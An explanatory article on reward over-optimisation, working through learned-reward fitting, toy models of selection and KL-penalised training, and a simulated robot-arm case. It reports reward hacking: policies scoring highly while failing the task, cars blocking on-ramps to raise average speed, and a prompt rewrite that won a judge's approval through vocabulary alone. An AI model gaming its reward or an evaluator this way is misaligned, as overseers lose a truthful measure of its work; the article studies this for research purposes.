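# When a learned reward rises and the task still fails: reward over-optimisation under weakly correlated rewards

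## Learned rewards, perceived performance and true success

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of machine-learning systems trained to maximise a learned score. When designers cannot write down what good behaviour is, they fit a scoring function to examples or human judgements and train a system to earn high scores from it. The scores rise, but the behaviour the designers wanted may improve for a while and then get worse, or may never improve if the scoring function is only weakly correlated with success at the task. Researchers have documented such failures in simulated robots, video games and language models. They are hard to detect because the score is often the only measure available during training.

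### Training towards a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation, such as a camera image or the text of a question, and a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, picks an action. A number called the reward scores how well the system is doing. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout. The training algorithm runs many rollouts, adds up the reward from each, and adjusts the network to make the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The algorithm has no information about the task except the reward, so nothing else in the procedure can correct an error in the reward.

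The reward is easy to write for chess (a win) or an arcade game (the points on the screen). It is much less clear how to write a function of a robot's sensors that rewards cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple hand-written formula often produces behaviour that scores well on the formula but isn't what the person wanted. A human could in principle score every rollout, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a small number of human judgements, fitted a function to predict them, and used that function as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip.

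That function is the learned reward, or reward model. Chatbot developers use the same method. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect feedback on an existing model's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and train the existing model to score higher on the reward model. The model before the third step is the base policy.

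### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a score. But a comparison carries no information about how much better the winner was, so the method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

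$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here R(A) is the learned reward added up over clip A, and the left-hand side is the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B. If the current reward function gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' scores.

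Fitting means adjusting the function until its predictions match the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, in which case the adjustment raises B's total and lowers A's. Raters also make plain mistakes, and a mistake on an obvious pair would badly distort the fit, because a gap of 10 between the totals produces a penalty of about 10. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

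The formula uses only the differences between clips' total rewards, so adding 100 to every clip's total changes no prediction. A learned reward of this kind therefore has no natural zero, and no point on its scale means "task done". A rising reward curve shows only that the policy is producing more of whatever the reward function scores highly.

### What training shows and what it hides

Perceived performance is how well the policy scores on the learned reward. True success is the share of attempts that complete the intended task, measured independently of the learned reward. For tasks that allow degrees of success, the corresponding measure is the true reward, which scores how well the policy does what the designer wants.

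Perceived performance is always visible, since the algorithm uses the learned score of every rollout to make its next update, and it can be plotted without any extra measurement. True success has to be measured separately, and designers mostly turn to learned rewards when they have no way to do that. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models are usually checked indirectly, by training a policy on the reward model and then having people evaluate the results. This is expensive and noisy. It also relies on human approval, the same signal that trained the reward, so whatever misled the raters the first time can mislead them again. Without fresh labels on the kind of behaviour the policy is moving towards, over-optimisation is hard to detect while it happens.

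Experimenters get around this by choosing tasks where a true measure exists and keeping that measure out of training. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, worked in simulators that expose the position of every object, so they could count completed tasks exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained policies against smaller models fitted to its choices. The large model is also learned and makes errors, so a "true" score in a language-model experiment is weaker evidence of success than a count of objects in a goal region. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent measure captures and to report both scores instead of only the gap between them, which changes whenever someone rescales the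 learned reward.

### Three patterns under one name

People use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" loosely for several situations in which perceived performance rises but something is wrong. At least three of them are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

In the bleakest, true success never rises. Tian and colleagues trained a robot arm whose learned reward was high after 350 epochs of training while true success stayed near zero. Wahi describes a relative of this from a working language-model system that looked for defects. An automatic rewrite of the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that a model acting as judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, by borrowing the judge's favoured vocabulary. The precision with which the system identified defects did not change. (No one retrained any weights here, and the score came from a judge with a rubric, so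 the parallel is loose.)

In other cases, such as the language models Gao and colleagues studied, true performance rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Increasing the learned reward improves true performance at first, so stopping earlier would have kept the gain.

In the remaining pattern, true success rises together with one particular kind of failure. This pattern is easy to miss because the overall success rate improves. For example, a robot might at first succeed in 20% of attempts, pick up the wrong object in 5%, and fumble in the rest. After training, it succeeds in 60% and picks up the wrong object in 35%. The policy has improved, but it has also learned a specific error, most likely one that the learned reward scores as a success.

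Gao and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean optimising so much that the true objective eventually suffers, so under this strict definition true performance must rise before it falls. Wahi turns this into a test of whether perceived performance went up and true performance went down between two successive stages of training. A robot arm stuck at zero success cannot meet the test, because its success rate cannot fall. The robot with the wrong object does not meet it either, as long as its overall success keeps rising.

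Other papers define these failures differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as training that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, using a learned reward that correlated with the true one on the base policy's behaviour. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never plausible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Under this definition, a policy that starts at 30% success, peaks at 60% and falls to 45% is over-optimised but has not hacked the reward, because it still ends above where it started. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out comparisons well but produces a poor policy when optimised. This term suits the flat case better because it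 does not require success to peak first.

An imperfect reward also does not always make true reward fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a large sweep of small artificial environments with imperfect rewards, in which true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest learned score. It proves that under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. True reward can climb throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start, and knowing that the learned reward is imperfect is not enough to predict which will happen.

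### Bad reward, failed training or a task too hard to explore

The reward is only one possible cause when a policy fails at its task. The training run may have broken down. Casper and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning is unstable, and its results can depend on the random starting point. Or the task may be too hard to explore, so trial and error almost never produces a rollout that receives any reward.

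*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) isolates the exploration problem. The reward in its experiments was correct, but the base model never found a rewarded answer to a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each. All four training methods finished at zero success, two of them after about five times as much training as the others. On a version with three branches of three nodes, where the base model began at about 20% success, all four solved the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains why training stalled in a case of software repair. Its training method learns from differences between rollouts in a group, so a group in which every rollout scores zero gives it nothing to learn from. The average reward was nearly flat, at about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, unlike a reward that rises while the task still fails.

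Three checks distinguish the possible causes of failure. The first tracks the learned reward during training. The second repeats the run with the true reward in place of the learned one and everything else held fixed. The third compares the learned reward's scores for the failing policy and a good policy.

| Cause of the failure | Learned reward during training | Same training on the true reward | Which policy the learned reward scores higher |
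|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward | Usually climbs | Succeeds | The failing one |
| Failed training | Flat or erratic | Usually fails too | The good one |
| Task too hard to explore | Flat | Fails | The good one |

None of the comparisons is reliable on its own. A rising curve shows that the algorithm can optimise the reward it has, but a flat curve doesn't rule out a problem with the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a reward which gives a middling score to a bad answer can stall a policy near that answer, even if the best answer still scores highest. The run on the true reward helps here because it shows whether the algorithm can learn the task within the same budget. Tian and colleagues gave every policy the same inputs and training algorithm and changed only the reward, so the reward was the obvious source of any difference in outcome.

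Tien and colleagues added direct scoring of both policies with the learned reward, the most informative of the three checks. If the failing policy gets the higher total, the learned reward favours the failure, and a better training algorithm would not fix it. The check requires a good policy for comparison, which usually comes from the run on the true reward. To distinguish failed training from a task that is too hard to explore, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a random policy ever receives any reward and whether a hand-scripted expert can solve the task.

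A policy that performs well does not prove that its learned reward is sound, either. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards failed to train a new policy even though their original policy had performed well.

### Correlation and distance from the base policy

Reward-signal correlation describes how closely learned and true reward move together. The Pearson correlation expresses each score as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its own average, multiplies the two values for each rollout, and averages the products. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, first replaces every score with its position in the ordering, so it ignores how large the gaps are. For example, suppose four rollouts have learned scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and true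 scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores put the rollouts in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the outlying 10 lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.89.

Suppose training then produces four new rollouts, with learned scores of 11, 12, 13 and 14 and true scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation on these four is −1 by either measure, and the Pearson correlation over all eight rollouts is 0.20, although neither scoring function has changed. A correlation depends on the set of rollouts used to compute it, so it means very little when that set isn't specified.

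This happens with real learned rewards. Tien and colleagues compared rewards fitted to error-free preferences with rewards fitted to noisy ones. The noisy rewards were closer to the true reward on the behaviour used for fitting, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning then produced. Laidlaw and colleagues account for this in their definition by computing the Pearson correlation only over the base policy's behaviour. The correlation also depends on what counts as one data point. Tian and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two rewards over time within each of 100 videos, then averaged the results. That average measures whether the rewards rise and fall together within an attempt, not whether the learned reward ranks good attempts above bad ones.

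KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the policies are identical. If the base policy gives one of two possible answers 1% of the time and the trained policy gives it half the time, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

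Gao and colleagues acknowledge that divergence is a limited measure. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar change in reward, so the same figure means different things under different methods. A policy can also diverge a lot without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

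## How a reward can be right on average and still train a policy that fails

A learned reward can score successes above most failures and still train a policy that almost never succeeds. Two models show how this happens. In the first, training means picking the highest-scoring rollout from a large batch. In the second, training shifts probability between three kinds of rollout, where one kind of failure scores slightly higher than success. Both models are unrealistic, but they are small enough to calculate in full.

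### The best of 1,000 rollouts

Suppose that learned reward p and true reward t each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

$$t = \rho\,p + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

where z is another standard normal quantity, independent of p. A rollout with a learned score of p has an expected true reward of ρp. At ρ = 0.6, for example, a learned score of 2 predicts a true reward of 1.2, give or take 0.8.

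If we draw 1,000 rollouts and keep the one with the highest learned score, that score averages about 3.24 whatever ρ is, so perceived performance is the same for a good reward and a poor one. Suppose a rollout succeeds when its true reward is above 3, which happens for about one unselected rollout in 740. At ρ = 0.6, the selected rollout has an expected true reward of 1.94 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Success requires a true reward 1.32 standard deviations above that expectation, which has a probability of about 9%.

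| Correlation ρ | Winner's expected true reward | Winner's chance of success | Correlation among the top 0.1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 9% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 42% | 0.47 |

(The success figures hold the winning score at its average. Letting it vary from batch to batch changes them by less than one percentage point.)

Even the reward with ρ = 0.1 is right on average, since selecting with it raises the chance of success from 0.14% to 0.36%. But someone who watched 100 of the selected rollouts would probably see no successes. Although 74% of batches contain at least one successful rollout, the learned reward usually ranks a failed one first.

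The weaker the correlation between the learned and true rewards, the more rollouts it takes to reach the same expected true reward by selection. For the expected true reward to reach 3 at ρ = 0.9, the learned score has to reach 3.33, and about one rollout in 2,300 scores above that. At ρ = 0.6 the score has to reach 5, which about one in 3.5 million exceeds. At ρ = 0.1 it has to reach 30, and the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁹⁷, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce such a rollout.

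The model is crude, but there is some evidence that it resembles real training. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) likens optimising language models to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons.

In this model, selection may help very little, but it never does harm, because ρp keeps growing with p. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that this remains true when the error in the score is correlated with the true reward, provided that both are normal and the true reward varies more than the error. The correlation between the learned score and the true reward among the selected rollouts still shrinks towards zero, though *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that it shrinks very slowly when the errors are normal. The last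 column of the table shows how far it has fallen among the top one in a thousand rollouts. Their learned scores are nearly the same, so the scores are little help in identifying the best of them.

### A near-miss that scores higher than success

The normal model explains success that stays low. Success that rises and then falls is easier to explain if the errors have some structure. In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has to place a cup on a shelf. Of 1,000 rollouts from the base policy, 900 are idle and get a learned score of 0.10. In another 90, the arm holds the cup over the shelf but never lets go, and these near-misses score 0.82. The remaining 10 succeed and score 0.80.

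This reward looks useful. Its correlation with success is 0.29, and its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, is 900/990, or 0.91. Its only mistake is scoring near-misses 0.02 higher than successes.

Language-model developers usually train against a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

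where r(y) is the learned reward of rollout y, the second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Differentiate with respect to π(y), adding a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

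Only r(y) and the logarithm differ between rollouts, so the logarithm must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The best policy under the objective is the base policy with each rollout reweighted by exp(reward/β). True reward doesn't appear in the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the result as an update of a prior belief, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty the optimum puts all its probability on whatever scores highest.

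At β = 0.1, the idle rollouts get a total weight of 900 × e¹ ≈ 2,400, the near-misses 90 × e^8.2 ≈ 327,700 and the successes 10 × e⁸ ≈ 29,800. Successes therefore make up 8.3% of the new policy's rollouts, up from 1%. Lowering β makes divergence cheaper and so allows more optimisation:

| β | Near-misses | Successes | Average learned reward | Correlation with success | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
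| Base policy | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.1718 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.8% | 0.2332 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 72.8% | 7.3% | 0.6753 | 0.12 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 8.3% | 0.8135 | −0.07 | 2.25 |
| 0.05 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.8186 | −0.95 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.8197 | −1.00 | 2.36 |
| 0.005 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.8200 | −1.00 | 2.40 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces idle rollouts with near-misses and successes. Success peaks at 8.4%, when β is about 0.12. By then few idle rollouts remain, and further optimisation mainly replaces successes with near-misses, whose reward is 0.02 higher. The ratio of near-misses to successes is e^(0.02/β) times what it was under the base policy. That factor is 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.005.

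The decline would be hard to spot from the training curves, because the learned reward would look like that of a converged run. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.005, success falls from 8.3% to 0.2%, but the learned reward rises by less than 1% and the divergence by only 0.15 nats.

A small change to the reward would reverse the outcome. If successes scored 0.84 instead of 0.80, the correlation on the base policy would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31, but success at β = 0.005 would be 86%. AUROC would reflect the change in this case, rising to 1. The correlation barely changes because it depends mostly on the 900 idle rollouts, while the result of heavy optimisation depends on the order of the few that score highest.

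Wahi worked through a similar case with five possible outputs, in which the learned reward overrates two rare, poor ones. Under the same reweighting, average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at β = 0.05. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to classes of outcome in robot training.

### Errors spread evenly across failures

A noisy reward is much less dangerous if every failure is equally likely to be rewarded by mistake. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training on pass/fail verdicts under this assumption. In their model, the outcome depends only on J, the pass rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Training eventually eliminates wrong answers if J is positive, with noise only slowing it down, and eliminates correct answers if J is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model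 on Python problems with artificial noise, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at J = 0, as their analysis predicted.

The robot example shows how much depends on the errors being spread evenly. If every rollout scoring above 0.5 passes, all the successes pass and so do 9% of the failures, which makes J 0.91. The failures that pass are always near-misses, which now receive the same reward as the successes, so reweighting can never raise the success rate above 10%. With evenly spread errors, training should approach perfect success. As the idle rollouts disappear, the pass rate among the remaining failures climbs from 9% to 100%, and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and say that their equation then gives only the current direction of learning.

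### When the base policy never succeeds

The formula multiplies each rollout's base probability by a finite number, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the 10 successes were removed from the robot example, no value of β would produce one, even if the learned reward would give a success a perfect score. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, in which training can amplify correct answers only if the policy sometimes produces them.

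Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that the final step in choosing each word gives every permitted word some probability, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, though in practice that chance may be far too small to matter. If one rollout in a million succeeds, a batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing a success. The formula assumes that the optimiser has access to every possible rollout, but a training algorithm can only reinforce behaviour it has sampled.

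Real training also draws fresh samples from a policy that keeps changing. Suppose that random variation in the arm's movements turns 1% of would-be near-misses into successes. This happens about once in 1,100 rollouts when near-misses make up 9% of them, and about once in 110 when they make up 91%. Exploration can in this way reach a success that the original policy would almost never have produced. But if the learned reward scores that success below the near-miss it came from, further training will suppress it again. Exploration can also find new failures that score even higher.

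Wu and colleagues measured how much new behaviour reinforcement learning finds by counting the questions that language models solved before and after training. A question counted as solved if at least one of many sampled answers was correct. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, failed 175 that the base model had solved, and shared 2,388 solved questions with it. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised a closely related model's success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every problem when it had 2,048 attempts. The rewards in these runs checked answers directly, so the results concern exploration and provide little evidence about bad rewards. *SAGE* (2026) proves that guided exploration can in principle reach correct answers that the base model practically never gives, but the proof doesn't show how to find a good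 guide.

### Rare errors that are very large

So far, the errors have been normal or limited to a gap of 0.02, but learned rewards might also make rare, enormous errors. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward while barely diverging from the base policy and earning no more true reward than it does.

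Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than x in the learned reward is 1/x³, for x above 1. Under the base policy, errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion rollouts and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average learned reward by about 15 with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 rollouts gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats. In both heavy-tailed cases, at least 99% of rollouts are no better than those of the base policy.

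The penalty is weak because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a rollout has become, and logarithms grow slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio of the probabilities without taking its logarithm. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The measured benefit in their language-model experiment was small. The best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. Repeat runs with the KL penalty varied by more than the 0.13 difference between the two penalties.

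The shape of the tail also matters for simple selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors independent of it. When the chance of a large error falls exponentially, stricter selection improves true reward up to a point and then has no further effect. With a heavier tail like the one above, true reward rises, falls sharply and returns to what it averaged without selection. In their plotted example, the correlation between score and true reward was above 0.99 before selection, but this still happened because the highest scores all came from errors that raised the score.

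Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in the reward models they tested. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would therefore require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so larger errors could still exist.

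Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under both conditions, weakening the KL penalty makes true reward grow without limit, as long as true reward has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true performance decline in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on true reward, though they also allow that those reward models may have had heavier tails.

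They give an example of such dependence in which every error is normal and averages zero. True reward is standard normal. The learned reward is exact for rollouts whose true reward is below −1 or above 1, and for the mediocre ones in between it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The overall correlation is a respectable 0.52. Rollouts that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, but for those that score above 3 the average is only 0.34, because nearly all of them are mediocre rollouts with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues put the average under ever stricter selection at 0. It should be 1, because rollouts at the top of the mediocre range need slightly less luck, but the conclusion that true reward stops growing with the score still holds.)

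### How real training departs from the models

The normal model describes a single round of selection from a fixed pool, but real training runs many rounds, each sampling from a policy that earlier rounds have changed. The model also assumes that ρ is the same across the whole range of rollouts, from worst to best. That assumption can be badly wrong when the top scores come from one kind of failure, as in the robot example.

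The reweighting formula describes the policy that a perfect optimiser would reach. A real run may stop long before then, and a neural network cannot adjust the probability of each rollout separately, because changing one behaviour also changes similar ones. A robot's policy also chooses only its movements, and their outcomes depend on physics. The three fixed scores are another simplification, because a real policy could refine its near-misses until they scored much higher than anything in the base policy's rollouts.

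The most important departure is that the correlation changes as the policy changes. The reweighting formula captures part of this with an exact rule. Lowering β slightly raises success if success and the learned reward are positively correlated on the current policy's own rollouts, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. In the robot example, the correlation crosses zero at β ≈ 0.12, where success peaks. The base policy's correlation of 0.29 correctly predicts that the first steps of training will help, but it can't predict when training will stop helping.

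Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in simulators. In one, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the training reward is average speed. When the cars drive like people, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But in training, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. That training reward was hand-written, but a language model trained on a learned reward without a penalty also ended up with a lower true reward than its base policy (9.2 against 16.4).

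## A robot arm told to push two objects together

In 2023, Tian and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a reward fitted to ranked videos, and tracked both that reward and true success during training. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.38 with the true reward on a set of videos, and the arm almost never completed its task.

### The task and its two rewards

The arm is a Franka, a model common in robotics laboratories. Two objects lie on a table, and the arm has to push them into a marked goal region. The imagined user wants the arm to push both objects together instead of one at a time. Tian and colleagues wrote this preference as a formula and used it as the true reward:

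$$r^*(s) = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are the objects' distances from the goal, and the last term is the distance between the objects. With distances in metres, the true reward is −0.5 if both objects start 40 cm from the goal and 10 cm apart. Pushing both halfway raises it to −0.3. Pushing one all the way and leaving the other where it started lowers it to −0.8, because the objects are now 40 cm apart. A rollout counts as a success if the arm completes the task with a high true reward.

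The learned reward had to recover this preference from camera images. A program standing in for the human user ranked the three videos in each of 150 triplets by their true reward. The triplets came at random from a collection with roughly even numbers of videos at each level of true reward, so the rankings covered bad, middling and good attempts. Tian and colleagues then trained a network on the rankings to turn an image directly into a score, the usual approach of Christiano and colleagues.

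The network was ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on a large set of photographs, and the fitting changed only its last layer. That layer turns 512 image features into 32 numbers, so it has about 16,000 weights. A ranking of three videos carries at most 2.6 bits of information, and 150 rankings carry at most 388 bits. Many settings of the weights could therefore reproduce the rankings, including some that relied on the wrong parts of the image.

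The policy was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step it received the true state of the scene as 18 numbers: ten for the arm's joints, six for the objects' positions and two for their distances from the goal. A robot in a kitchen wouldn't have this information. Because the policy had the true state, it couldn't fail by misreading the camera images, which affected training only through the reward.

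### A high score without success

After 350 epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training), the policy scored highly under the learned reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. Stopping sooner would not have helped, because no earlier version of the policy was worth going back to.

Tian and colleagues compared the two rewards to find out whether the training algorithm or the learned reward caused the failure. The learned score rose during training, and the same algorithm reached about 70% success in the same number of epochs when trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore most likely caused the failure.

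It is less clear what was wrong with the learned reward. Tian and colleagues don't report how it would have scored the policy trained on the true reward, a comparison that Tien and colleagues made in another experiment. The learned reward may have scored the failing policy higher than the good one. It may instead have scored the good policy higher, but training got stuck because every way of reaching that policy went through lower-scoring behaviour. In that case, better exploration or starting from expert demonstrations might have helped the policy learn the task.

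The reward network was also frozen while the policy trained. In the original method of Christiano and colleagues, people keep comparing new clips as the policy changes, so they can mark down bad behaviour once it appears. The robot-arm experiment had no such correction, and Tian and colleagues leave updating the reward network during training to future work.

### The arm and the background

To see what the reward network had learned, Tian and colleagues made attention maps showing which regions of an image contribute most to the network's output. ResNet-18 computes features at each position on a grid over the image, and normally averages them before the last layer. For the maps, they instead applied the last layer separately at each grid position and plotted the average of its outputs there. With 150 triplets, the network relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, and less on the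 objects and the goal region, which determine the true reward.

Tian and colleagues don't describe what the arm did to get its score, but the network may have been scoring the arm's position. Such a network would rank many of the videos correctly, because in a good video the arm usually ends up near the goal after pushing the objects there. A policy could then get a high score by moving the arm to the goal and leaving the objects behind.

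The maps are fairly weak evidence for the explanation. They cover only a few images, and they show which parts of an image the network uses but not whether those parts raise or lower the score. A more direct test would be to hold the objects still, move only the arm, and record how much the learned reward changes.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of the general mechanism in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They wanted a simulated arm to pick up a large box, but every comparison in their data showed a large red box and a small blue one. A reward network can fit such data perfectly by scoring colour, and it will then favour a small red box over a large blue one. To prevent this, they ask for a short reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction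 in the space where the network represents videos, and the fitting makes the preference depend on differences along that direction. When the colours swapped, or the data changed in similar ways, the resulting rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods. The experiment shows that co-occurring features can mislead a learned reward, but Hwang and colleagues deliberately made the correlation perfect. The strength of the correlation between arm position and success in the Franka videos is unknown.

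More data might also break such correlations. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of triplets to 300, the attention map shifted slightly towards the objects but still gave a lot of weight to the arm. The policy also improved slightly.

### Scoring the robot against expert videos

Tian and colleagues proposed an alternative called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which uses the same rankings only to train the network to recognise which videos the user considers similar. A fixed formula then scores the robot by its similarity to videos of an expert.

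The first stage fits the representation, meaning the 32 numbers that the network computes from each image. If the user ranks video i first, j second and k third, the method assumes that j should be closer to i than k is. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with distances in place of rewards:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

With distances of 0.5 to j and 2 to k, the formula gives the user's ranking a probability of 82%. Fitting adjusts the last layer to raise this probability across all the triplets, which moves the second-ranked video closer to the best one and the third farther away.

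The distance d comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the robot's T frames is like a pile of sand weighing 1/T, and each of the expert's T frames is like a hole that holds 1/T. The cost per unit of sand moved from a pile to a hole is the difference between the two frames' representations, measured for example by the angle between them. A transport plan μ lists how much sand goes from each pile to each hole. The optimal plan μ* has the lowest total cost, and that cost is the distance d between the videos.

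The second stage turns the plan into a reward. Each robot frame receives minus the cost of moving its own pile:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} c_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Suppose an expert video has three frames, with the objects at the start, halfway and at the goal. Let the cost of matching two frames be 0 if they show the same stage, 0.5 if they show neighbouring stages and 1 if one shows the start and the other the goal. A robot that never moves the objects has three "start" frames, which must be matched to the three expert frames at a total cost of (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, so its total reward is −0.5. A robot that gets halfway and stops earns −0.17, and one that matches the expert earns 0. The reward therefore rises with partial progress, so the training algorithm can learn from it long before the robot first succeeds.

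Tian and colleagues used 10 expert videos and compared each rollout with the one that matched it most closely. They also added a term that favours spreading each pile over several holes, so that the Sinkhorn algorithm could find an approximate solution quickly.

RAPL reached about 70% success with 150 triplets, the same as training on the true reward. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), an extended version of the original paper, Tian, Wu and colleagues report that success fell slowly with fewer triplets, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

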